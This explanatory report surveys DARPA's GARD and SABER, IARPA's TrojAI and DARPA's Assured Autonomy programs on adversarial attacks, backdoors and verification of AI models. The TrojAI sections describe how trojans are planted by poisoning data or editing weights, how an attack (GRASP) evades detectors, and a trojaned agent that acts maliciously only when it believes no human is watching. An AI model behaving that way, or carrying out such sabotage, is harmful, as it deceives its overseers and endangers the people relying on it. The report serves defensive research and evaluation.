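| DIBD, images | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| DIBD, sound and video | 1.3 | 10 | 100 |
| New in the tests | One sensor | Several sensors, black-box attacks, backdoors | Mixed types of sensor, white-box attacks |

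In the example, no defense could have met the phase 2 goal for images, which was a DIBD of more than 2. A perfect defense would bring accuracy under attack back to 90 percent, giving a DIBD of (90 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10) = 2.

This happens because the DIBD equals the new defense's DFOM divided by the baseline's. A perfect defense has a DFOM of 1, so if the baseline already recovers half of the lost accuracy, the DIBD can't exceed 2. The goal of 100 for sound and video was possible only if the baseline recovered less than 1 percent of the lost accuracy. In the example, accuracy with the baseline defense would have to be below 10.8 percent, compared with 10 percent with no defense. That may have been realistic in 2019, when hardly anyone had worked on defending audio models, but the goal made less sense as the baseline improved.

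DARPA called these numbers initial metrics and planned to judge them alongside the computation required, energy use and the type of attack. A defense could exceed its goal and still be too slow to use. DARPA also noted that a related measure, the gap between *N* and *M*, "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense". The DFOM has much the same weakness, because *M* depends on how hard the attacker tries to beat the new defense.

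### The public tools

GARD had about 15 partners. Draper said that universities developed most of the new defenses, while organizations such as IBM, the nonprofit MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies did most of the work on testing. Some academics worked in teams with companies. Intel, for example, was the prime contractor for a team it led with Georgia Tech.

DARPA (2021) released GARD's main tools to the public in December 2021. Armory, the program's testbed, lets an evaluator run a defense against known attacks in set scenarios, change the conditions and repeat the test. It relies heavily on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of attacks and defenses for developers. ART began outside GARD, but the program paid to extend it.

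The release included APRICOT, MITRE's collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed adversarial patches in real scenes. Google contributed defenses that its researchers knew were broken. Other researchers could practice on these "test dummies" and learn how a defense that looks strong can fail. DARPA had noticed that people often expected a defense to work against many attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated it.

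DARPA's program summary, *GARD*, lists these tools but gives no scores against the goals for the three phases. Individual papers report some numbers, but the researchers usually chose the tests themselves.

### Two defenses

Liu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland developed Segment and Complete with GARD funding. It protects an object detector by finding an adversarial patch and blacking it out, without requiring the detector to be retrained.

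The method has two stages. First, a separate network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. The researchers trained it on images with patches and then on new patches designed to fool it, which is adversarial training applied to a much smaller model. The second stage, shape completion, corrects mistakes in the marking. Suppose the patch is a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the method tolerates errors of up to 10 percent. It blacks out every square of that size in the image that differs from the marked area by no more than 1,000 pixels. If the network has made no more than 1,000 errors, the real patch must be among these squares, so the method blacks out the whole patch.

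On everyday photographs, a patch of this size reduced the undefended detector's score from 49.0 to 14.4. Adversarial training raised it only to 18.6. Segment and Complete raised it to 44.0, even when the attacker knew about the defense, and did not reduce the score on normal images. DARPA's formulas give this defense a DFOM of 0.86 and a DIBD of 7.0. The DFOM falls between the goals for the second and third phases, while the DIBD is more than twice the final goal for images. The two results differ mostly because the baseline, adversarial training, was weak.

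Segment and Complete also worked on overhead images, which are closer to those used in military surveillance. A patch of the same size cut the score on these images from 27.2 to 5.3, and the defense raised it to 22.1.

The results on printed patches are less conclusive. On a set of 138 APRICOT photographs, the defense reduced the number of successful attacks from 11 to three, or from 7.97 to 2.17 percent. This is encouraging, but more than nine in ten of the attacks had failed without any defense. The researchers had made the patches to fool other detectors, and it is harder to fool a detector that a patch wasn't made for.

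*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), which also lists GARD's call number, presents a defense against poisoned training data. The method divides the data into many separate parts, trains a model on each and uses the answer that gets the most votes. An added example ends up in only one part, so it can corrupt at most one vote. If 70 models vote for "stop sign" and 30 for "speed limit", an attacker must change 20 votes to force a tie, so up to 19 poisoned examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain.

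*Deep Partition Aggregation* presents this as the first certified defense against such a broad class of poisoning. Each model learns from only a small part of the data, so it will usually be less accurate. The guarantee also covers only a limited number of poisoned examples, which gives little reassurance to a developer who collects millions of files from the internet. GARD continued to fund research on this approach, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) lists the program as one of nine sources of support.

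Defenses against poisoning were difficult to compare. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey by researchers including several with GARD funding, noted that the field lacked controlled comparisons, which is a good argument for a shared testbed.

### The handover to the Pentagon

In March 2024, DARPA official Matt Turek said the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Turek described a sticker that might make a model classify a tank as a school bus. The office could adapt the tools to military needs and share them across the Defense Department.

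The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing in 2025, because the program was ending. Draper expected IBM to continue work on ART, and Two Six on Armory, after DARPA's funding ended.

The handover gave the military access to the tools but did not guarantee that it would use them. A year later, DARPA wrote on the page for its new SABER program that there was still only "a limited ability" to assess deployed military AI for such weaknesses.

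### When attackers adapt

The main criticism of research on defenses is that many defenses fail once an attacker takes them into account. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. A year later, they and Anish Athalye published *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which describes defenses that seem strong because they interfere with the attacker's calculations.

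JPEG compression is a simple example. Saving an image as a JPEG removes fine detail, which can destroy the attacker's pattern. Compression also rounds values, which prevents the attacker from calculating how a small change to the original image would affect the model. The attacker can get around this by pretending, for that calculation only, that compression leaves the image unchanged. This approximation is accurate enough to guide the attack.

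Liu and colleagues used this technique on three older defenses. The table shows the detector's scores with a 100-by-100-pixel patch, first under an attack designed without regard to the defense and then under one adapted to it. The last two columns show the results of applying DARPA's DFOM formula to those scores.

| Defense | Score, fixed attack | Score, adaptive attack | DFOM, fixed | DFOM, adaptive |
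|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 37.2 | 18.0 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Spatial smoothing | 38.1 | 17.5 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 35.2 | 15.9 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial training | 18.6 | 18.6 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Segment and Complete | 45.0 | 44.0 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

JPEG compression easily beats GARD's first goal of 0.3 and almost reaches the second goal of 0.7 against the fixed attack, but it is nearly useless against the adaptive attack. Adversarial training looks like the worst defense in the fixed test, but its score does not change in the adaptive test because it has no separate filter for the attacker to work around. An evaluator who ran only the fixed test would have ranked the defenses, apart from Segment and Complete, in almost the reverse order.

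Even that result is provisional, because Liu and colleagues were testing their own defense. They used the strongest adaptive attack they had found, but an outsider with more time might find a better one. The defense also becomes less effective as patches get fainter, because it has less to detect.

One reply to the criticism is to prove that a defense works. A proof covers every attack within its threat model, including ones that nobody has invented yet. *DetectorGuard* (2021) makes this argument about attacks that use a patch to hide an object. It notes that the first two practical defenses against patches, one of them local gradient smoothing, failed against attackers who knew about them.

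Proofs have limits too. DetectorGuard raises an alarm when it suspects a hidden object but does not remove the patch, so the car still faces the problem that led DARPA to exclude detection alone. Segment and Complete's guarantee that it will remove a patch holds only if its network has already found most of the patch, which an attacker can try to prevent. A proof for one patch also does not cover an attack that uses two. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program extended formal guarantees to whole vehicles, not just their cameras.

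Draper replied that he did not expect anyone to find a defense that would be "perfect forever", any more than they had in ordinary cybersecurity. But if developers all used the same toolbox, someone could respond to each new attack with a new defense, and everyone else could install it quickly. Companies handle flaws in ordinary software this way, and it is probably the most realistic aim for a four-year program. However, a software patch usually removes the flaw it was written for, whereas a new defense may just force the attacker to run the calculation again.

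He also admitted that the theory lagged. Engineers can estimate how much security a longer encryption key provides, but machine learning had no equivalent. This was a considerable shortfall, since a sound theoretical foundation was the first of GARD's three objectives. The problem may have been too hard to solve in four years.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Defending object detection remains an open problem more than four years after GARD's researchers reported their results on overhead images, and researchers continue to publish defenses without settling on one. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) cites new methods against patches from every year between 2021 and 2024, including some that treat a patch as a statistical outlier. *ARMOR* (August 2026) proposes another way to train models to identify objects from the air when few training images are available.

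The danger this poses outside the laboratory is less clear. In its March 2025 call for a successor program, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA pointed out that most published attacks assume complete control of the input and full access to the model. On a battlefield, an attacker has to place a patch where a moving camera will see it, at an unknown angle and in changing light. DARPA therefore treated the published success rates as an upper bound and called it an open question whether real attacks would come close. The low success rate of the APRICOT patches fits this view.

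Real systems also have weak points that laboratory studies leave out. An attacker might break into the database that an army uses to retrain its models, or interfere with a sensor by radio. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". He added that companies were now testing language models for weaknesses but paying little attention to the older kinds of machine learning used on the battlefield.

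### SABER

SABER is a two-year program to build a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would to find its weaknesses. The targets are autonomous vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA limited the program to models that classify or detect things and excluded generative AI.

The program has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make helicopter-style drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise includes four experiments. The team starts with existing tools to establish a baseline, then uses new ones that DARPA's performers developed. Nobody gives the attackers passwords or a copy of the model in advance, so they must first find a way in.

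Attackers can use printed patches, hacking or electronic warfare, as long as they target the AI. For example, they can break into a vehicle to change its AI model, but not to take direct control of the steering. DARPA measures the attacks' effect, their cost and the time they take. An attack that works but takes a week to prepare may not threaten a moving convoy.

SABER reverses several of GARD's rules. GARD's teams developed defenses and were supposed to leave new attacks to others. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the new program "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share what it learns with the people who run the target systems. SABER also covers ways to attack an enemy's AI-enabled drones, so some of the results could become weapons.

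The program is much harder for universities to join than GARD was. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance at the secret level or higher, and the lead researcher should be a US citizen. Foreign students can contribute only if they are permanent residents or otherwise count as "US persons", and their university must keep them away from classified work. Researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish anything, whereas GARD's required deliverables included papers.

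Companies won two of the contracts announced in 2026. The defense contractor BAE Systems received $3.9 million, Military Aerospace reported in February (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in the field tests.

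## IARPA's TrojAI program on hidden backdoors

IARPA's TrojAI program addressed the possibility that someone had sabotaged a model before its owners received it, whereas DARPA's GARD program dealt mostly with attacks on models that their owners had built honestly. Many organizations buy models, or download and adapt them, and seldom see how the original developer trained them. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the program's official page, gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to label anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The model would pass ordinary tests, since nobody would think to test that patch, and would fail only when enemy soldiers wore it.

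IARPA issued its call for proposals in May 2019, and work began in 2020. The agency first planned a two-year effort, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), but in 2022 it added a second phase on removing trojans as well as finding them. The prime contractors were the chip designer Arm, the defense contractor Peraton and two research institutes, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute. Universities such as Purdue, Indiana and Boston joined their teams. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the program's final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, credits a group from Purdue and the University of Massachusetts with the highest scores in many of the tests.

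### How a trojan gets into a model

Attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (2020), Majurski, Juba and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labeled "speed limit sign". The model trains on these pictures along with thousands of normal stop signs, so it learns to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a yellow square, which is called the trigger. The trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would notice the mistakes.

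An attacker may need very little poisoned data. Reese and colleagues cite research in which poisoning 0.001 percent of a language model's early training data was enough to make it fail on command, even after developers later trained it to be safe and helpful. An attacker who has the finished model can instead edit its weights, the numbers set during training. One such technique needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions, and the trigger often worked nearly every time.

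### Why the program inspected finished models

IARPA considered it impractical to defend against trojans by checking the training data, because developers increasingly rely on vast public collections that nobody can monitor. Some collections are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and replace the images there. Someone who buys a model may also never receive its training data. Trojans can also survive when a developer adapts an existing model to a new task, even if the data used for the adaptation is clean.

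TrojAI therefore sought software that could inspect a finished model before anyone used it. This matched the position of a government buyer, but it made the problem much harder. The detector had only the model and perhaps a few clean examples to work from, with no information about what the trigger looked like, what it did or whether there was one.

### The test rounds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with help from three other laboratories. The evaluators trained 19,264 models for 27 datasets, and about half had trojans. The tasks included recognizing images, analyzing text, playing simple games and detecting malicious software. Only 194 of the models, or about 1 percent, were large language models, because these cost so much to train and store.

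Most rounds had three sets of models. NIST published the training set with labels so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept the test set on its own computers, where teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours. A third set, also hidden, let NIST check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated attempts. The detectors ran without internet access or human help. NIST posted the results on a public leaderboard that outside researchers could also enter.

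NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Teams responded by lowering their detectors' stated confidence, which improved the score without improving detection. The program then switched to ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

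The trojans became more varied over time. In the first image rounds, a colored polygon on a traffic sign changed the model's answer. Later triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one color, and some were filters that tinted the whole picture. In object detection, a patch could make the model miss a single zebra while still detecting the rest of the herd.

The game-playing models had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In one round, five lava squares arranged in a cross made a trojaned player walk into the lava. This trigger was more realistic than altering the player's sensor data, because an attacker could arrange the pattern in the player's surroundings. The evaluators also tried to get players to develop deceptive behavior without planting it, but failed.

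### Weight analysis

The program's teams developed two main families of detectors. The first, weight analysis, looks for traces of the trojan in the model's weights:

1. Collect many models that are known to be clean or trojaned.
2. Summarize each layer's weights with statistics such as the largest value, the average and the spread.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these statistics.
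4. Compute the same statistics for the suspect model and let the classifier estimate the probability of a trojan.

The method can be very fast because it does not require running the suspect model or guessing the trigger. ICSI's version checked all the models in a malware round in about ten minutes.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, explained one reason why a trojan leaves a trace. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger must make the classifier label any image a "speed limit sign", the row for that answer has to respond to an unusually wide range of inputs, so it builds up large positive weights. The researchers add up each row and test whether one total is an outlier. If the totals are 10, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 25, the gap between the two highest is 12 and the full range is 15, so the test statistic is 12 ÷ 15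 = 0.8, which is high enough to be suspicious.

Comparing weights across models is difficult because an engineer can shuffle the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. The thousandth weight in one model may not correspond to the thousandth weight in another. One solution is to sort the weights by size before comparing them. For small networks that classify handwritten digits, this raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. However, it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 for a group of image models in a 2022 round. Developers had adapted these models from existing ones, so the weights already lined up, and sorting discarded useful information about their positions.

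The more serious limitation is that weight statistics may not reveal a trojan in a large network, where many tiny changes can add up to the same effect as a few large ones. A small network has little spare capacity, so a trojan has to change some weights a lot. Weight analysis also needs many labeled examples of similar models. It produces only a probability, and a buyer might want stronger evidence before rejecting a contractor's model.

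### Trigger inversion

The second family, trigger inversion, can provide that evidence because it tries to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early method that several of the program's teams compared their own with, searches for the smallest change that forces the model to give a chosen answer *t*:

minimize over m and δ: the average of L(f((1 − m) × x + m × δ), t) over clean images x, plus λ × ‖m‖₁

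Here *f* is the model and *x* is a clean image. The mask *m* sets how much of each pixel to replace, on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ is the replacement pattern. The loss *L* is small when the model outputs *t*. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly the search favors small masks.

The detector solves this problem for every possible answer and compares the sizes of the masks. Making a clean model classify all kinds of signs as speed limit signs usually requires covering a large part of each picture, but a small yellow square is enough in a trojaned model. If nine answers need masks of 800 to 1,200 pixels and the tenth needs only 60, the tenth is probably the attacker's target, and its mask and pattern show roughly what the trigger looks like.

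The calculation is similar to an adversarial patch attack, and it causes false alarms because even a clean model may have a small patch that fools it. The evaluators tried to reduce false alarms by making their models accurate and fairly robust to adversarial examples, but teams still had to develop ways to filter them out.

Trigger inversion is also slow. If a trigger affects only one kind of object, the detector may have to search every pair of original and target answers, and a model with 100 answers has 9,900 pairs. In one object detection round, teams had ten minutes per model, but several existing methods took 50 hours on average. The Purdue group's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by starting with the most promising pairs and dropping unpromising searches early.

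Text is also difficult because the search relies on measuring the effect of small changes, and there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "car". The Purdue group's PICCOLO replaced each unknown word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The search could adjust these probabilities gradually until a few words stood out. PICCOLO then tested whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of those words, so it did not need to recover the exact phrase. It reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

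### Scores by domain

The best trigger inversion score was between 0.91 and 0.93 in the image rounds from June 2020 to February 2021, and between 0.92 and 0.95 in the text rounds from March 2021 to January 2022. The table compares the two families in seven later rounds, using the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
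|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detection, more varied | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Game with a line of lava | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Game with randomly placed lava | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detection | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

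Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew. The results do not clearly support this, since weight analysis did as well or better in five of the seven rounds, and trigger inversion had a large lead only in the more varied object detection round. The right-hand column also includes some methods that do not reconstruct a trigger. In the game rounds, for example, SRI measured how a player's choices responded to small changes in its input, and found that lava strongly deterred clean players but not trojaned ones.

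The most impressive result was for large language models, where the Purdue group's BAIT and a method from SRI both scored 1.00 in April 2024. BAIT searches for the attacker's planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each word or word fragment in the vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. This works because a model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it once given the first few words, even without the trigger.

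But the hidden test set for that round had only 12 models, and the evaluators found that their trojans were too easy to detect. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given the word "mercury", a trojaned model would generate the other two words because the phrase had appeared so often in its training data. For a later round, the evaluators trained models to answer a question correctly and then advertise a made-up product related to it. The wording of the advertisement changed each time, so there was no fixed sentence to find. The final report's table of trigger inversion results has no score for the later round.

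### Looking inside trojaned language models

The evaluators also investigated whether a trojan can be detected in a language model's internal activity. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the activity at one layer. To build a probe, they subtracted the average activity when the trojan was inactive from the average when it was active, and used the result as a direction. The further a new input's activity lay in that direction, the more likely the trojan was active.

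Researchers trained probes for the trojans in 40 language models. Using the best layer for each trojan, they measured an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 for trojans trained with the attacker's response right after the trigger, but only 0.865 for those whose response could come anywhere later in the text. For most trojans, the scores stopped rising after about the fourth of the model's 32 layers, which suggests that the model detects the trigger early.

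A probe might learn to recognize only the trigger's last word, so the evaluators also trained probes on clean examples that ended with the same word but lacked the rest of the phrase. The best scores hardly changed. A buyer couldn't use these probes to check an unfamiliar model, because training them requires examples with the real trigger. The probes might be useful for monitoring a model after someone has found its trojan.

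Sparse autoencoders do not require a known trigger. They break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers then try to work out what each one represents. The evaluators trained the autoencoders on one clean and one trojaned question-answering model. Some features clearly corresponded to ideas such as quantity or music.

The trojaned model's trigger was the word "playfully". If the autoencoders had found a feature for the trojan, texts with "playfully" should have activated a noticeably different set of features in that model. At several layers, the sets did differ more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. But the trojaned model also showed larger differences when the evaluators compared ordinary texts with each other, so the trigger could not explain the result. The experiment was inconclusive, and two models were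 too few to show much either way.

### Natural trojans

Detectors sometimes flagged a clean model that turned out to have a real weakness. A model can learn a shortcut that nobody planted, such as associating cows with grass, and someone who discovers the shortcut can use it like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans.

The evaluators tested a clean model that sorts images of places into categories. On images of military facilities, its performance between 8 and 9 a.m. differed from its performance at other times by far more than chance would explain. An adversary who knew when the model did badly could schedule activities for those times. The analysis was exploratory, and the evaluators tried many time windows and reported the largest effect, so other researchers would need to confirm it on new images.

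The Purdue group's Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish natural trojans from planted ones. It first finds the internal features that distinguish two classes. If two people differ only in their noses, for example, swapping the noses in their photographs swaps the model's answers. Ex-Ray then checks whether a suspected trigger works through the same features. If it does, the trigger is probably natural. Removing these false alarms made several existing detectors more accurate.

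The distinction between planted and natural trojans matters if an agency wants to know whether a contractor betrayed it. It matters much less for safety, since the model will fail in either case. Natural trojans are also the part of the program closest to alignment research, because they are unintended behaviors produced by ordinary training. But there is little research on them in language models. Even the experiments in the final report's chapter on the subject used models with planted triggers.

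### Weak transfer between domains

IARPA wanted detectors that would work on many kinds of AI. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. Many did well only on the round they were made for, although all three rounds involved the same task. The leading team's detectors, however, transferred better as the program went on.

Some teams also overfitted to the published models. In the February 2021 round, early entries from the leading team did very well on those models and poorly on the hidden ones. A separate comparison showed no sign that teams had exploited the test set through repeated submissions, so NIST's precautions seem to have worked.

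Adapting detectors from images to text or games required substantial new work. The idea of trigger inversion carried over, but the search method did not. Within a domain, detectors sometimes transferred more easily. SRI's detector for the first lava game scored 0.98 on the second without adjustment, probably because it tested whether the player avoided lava, which was basic to both games.

### Removing a trojan

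A large model may be too expensive to throw away, so IARPA also funded research on repairing models. The program scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

Fidelity = [(S_before − S_after) ÷ S_before] × (A_after ÷ A_before)

*S* is the attack's success rate and *A* is the model's accuracy on normal inputs. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 100 to 20 percent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

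One method, Selective Amnesia, trains the model on randomly labeled data until it loses both the trojan and its ability to do its task, then retrains it with a small set of clean examples. Another, from SRI, corrects the model's internal activity whenever an input looks suspicious, without changing the weights. It scored at least 0.94 in the image round, compared with 0.52 for deleting some of the weights.

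Results for language models were much worse. In a leaderboard snapshot with entries up to December 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, not far above the 0.45 for NIST's own example program. Triggers still worked 66 percent of the time on average in the best entry's repaired models. Another team reduced this to about 41 percent, but its models then scored only 25 percent on a four-choice general knowledge test, the same as guessing.

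Even a high fidelity score does not prove that the trojan is gone, because fidelity measures how often the known trigger works. A real defender would not know the trigger, and a slightly different one might still succeed. A few repair methods offer mathematical guarantees, but Reese and colleagues conclude that most rely on rules of thumb that a determined attacker can get around. They describe complete removal as an unsolved scientific problem.

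### Why large language models remain unsolved

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say that they make traditional detection methods obsolete. TrojAI twice achieved a perfect score on these models, but both times the backdoors used fixed phrases to trigger fixed responses.

One difficulty is the number of possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments, there are about 2 × 10²² different five-item phrases. Detectors must narrow the search with assumptions about the trigger or the response that an attacker can violate. A search also can't reconstruct a trigger that isn't a specific piece of text. In one experiment, program researchers planted a trojan that responded to the topic of computer science, whatever words the user chose. In other research, a trojaned AI agent acted maliciously only when it concluded that no human was watching.

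Backdoors are harder to detect in larger models, because weight analysis becomes less sensitive and trigger inversion requires more computation. The program's largest test models had about 9 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models had even then. In February 2024, program manager Kristopher Reese told IARPA that the teams were "proving that this is not an unsolvable problem". The final report, which came after another two years of rapid progress in AI, was more pessimistic.

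### What organizations can use

The program's main products are the models, the detectors and many published papers. NIST required official entries to work with a standard interface and be able to retrain themselves on new models, so that an agency could use the entries after the program ended. SRI and its university partners also released code for several methods.

IARPA had hoped many outside researchers would enter the public competition. Reese and colleagues admit that fewer entered than they wanted, though they say the datasets have become a standard in AI safety research. Their advice to organizations relies only partly on the program's detectors. They recommend a dedicated red team or certification body to test models before critical use, records of where models and data came from, input filters and continuous monitoring. This is sensible, because an organization that can't be sure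 a model is clean needs to limit the damage the model could do.

### Planted trojans and real attackers

TrojAI's results are useful only if its test trojans resemble what an attacker would plant. Nobody can check this directly, because there are no known real cases for comparison. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". When researchers ran the program's methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks. This is only weak evidence that the repositories are free of trojans, because the researchers had developed the methods on NIST's trojans and might have missed other kinds.

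In some ways, the tests were easier than detecting real attacks. The evaluators wanted trojans that worked reliably, so in the April 2024 language round they accepted a model only if every trigger succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. A real attacker might accept a trigger that works one time in five if it is harder to detect. Real attackers can also study the published detectors. Program researchers demonstrated the risk with GRASP, a way of planting trojans that evades gradient-based trigger inversion while the trigger keeps working.

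The evaluators tried to anticipate such attackers. Before the Android malware round, they tested existing trojan detectors against several kinds of trojan. One detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the hardest kind. They also trained malware detectors on correctly labeled files, so checking the labels would have revealed nothing wrong.

In another respect, the tests were harder than detecting trojans in practice. NIST trained models from scratch when it could, so that their weights would have little in common. An attacker is more likely to download a popular model, add a trojan and upload it under a similar name. A defender who recognizes the original can analyze only the weights that changed, which is much easier.

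The proportion of trojaned models was also unrealistic. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If half the models have trojans, as in NIST's tests, nine out of ten alarms are correct. If only one in 1,000 has a trojan, the detector raises about 110 false alarms for every correct one. An agency that screens hundreds of downloaded models would need a far lower false alarm rate, or an easy way to investigate each alarm.

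Attackers may also have easier options. Researchers have found models in public repositories that run malicious code on the user's computer without a hidden trigger. TrojAI's detectors examine what a model has learned, so they might miss such code, and ordinary security software might be more useful.

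## DARPA's Assured Autonomy program and formal guarantees

A detector from IARPA's TrojAI program gives a buyer the probability that a model has a hidden flaw. A regulator who certifies an aircraft wants stronger evidence, because the aircraft must meet its safety requirements on every flight. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, planned for May 2018 to April 2022, funded research on producing such evidence for vehicles that rely on machine learning.

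Engineers usually set out the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument in which each claim about safety rests on test results, design analyses or smaller claims. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), the program manager's briefing to bidders, contrasted two braking systems. In the first, electronics pass the driver's pedal command to the brakes, and engineers can make a safety case because they know how each part should respond. In the second, a neural network monitors the road and the car brakes automatically to avoid a collision. Nobody could make a comparable case for the second system because the network's response to an unfamiliar scene is hard to predict.

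Existing standards were little help because they mostly dealt with systems that have a human operator and assumed that a system stops learning once it is in use, according to the program's web page, DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*. More testing was also unrealistic. Neema cited an estimate by the research institute RAND that proving the safety of self-driving cars on the road could take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. The uses DARPA had in mind included unmanned aircraft that share controlled airspace with passenger planes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017).

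### What DARPA asked for

The August 2017 call had four technical areas. Teams in the first developed design-time tools to prove that a system meets a requirement or to find simulated conditions in which it fails. The second covered monitors that track a system while it runs and guards that intervene if it is about to break a safety rule.

DARPA called the third area dynamic assurance. A normal assurance case is a document that engineers finish before a vehicle enters service. DARPA wanted one that a computer could re-evaluate during use, based on what Neema called conditional evidence. For example, a proof might show that an aircraft stays near the runway centerline as long as its camera has a clear view. A monitor checks the view, and if the camera gets dirty, the proof no longer applies and the aircraft should stop.

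Teams in the fourth area supplied the vehicles and test problems, and could not also develop the tools. The vehicles had to be unclassified, which made it easier for universities to take part. DARPA expected to use two different platforms so that the tools would work on more than one kind of vehicle.

Neema's briefing included these targets:

| | Before the program | Phase 1 (18 months) | Phase 2 (15 months) | Phase 3 (15 months) |
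|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that tools can verify | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
| Extra computing load from monitors | None to compare | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence | None to compare | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | One tenth as many | One hundredth | One thousandth |

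The dimensions are the variables that describe the system's state, such as position, speed and heading. These goals were only illustrations, unlike those of DARPA's GARD program on attacks that deceive AI, and each team had to propose metrics that suited its own method. That made sense for such different tools, but it left no common score for comparing them.

### How to verify a neural network

Verification aims to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in some range, whereas a test covers one input at a time. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers about the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the one with the lowest score.

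1. **State the property.** This consists of a range of inputs and an output that must not occur. For instance, if the other aircraft is close and directly ahead, "no turn needed" must never have the lowest score.
2. **Bound the first layer.** Each neuron adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights. To find its smallest possible value, the verifier combines the low end of every input that has a positive weight with the high end of every input that has a negative weight. The largest value comes from the opposite choice.
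3. **Continue to the output.** The ranges from one layer become the inputs to the next.
4. **Check the result.** If the final range excludes the forbidden output, the verifier has proved the property. If it doesn't, the network may really be unsafe, or the bounds may just be too loose.

Loose bounds are the main technical difficulty, and a tiny network shows why. It has one input, *x*, between 0 and 1, and two neurons that each compute ReLU(*x*), a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. Since the two values are equal, the true output is always 0.

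The verifier finds that each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1. Based on these bounds alone, the smallest difference is 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1, so the verifier reports a range of [−1, 1]. This range contains the true answer, but it also includes the case where one neuron gives 0 while the other gives 1, which can't happen. If the property requires the output to stay below 0.5, the verifier fails to prove it, even though the property is true.

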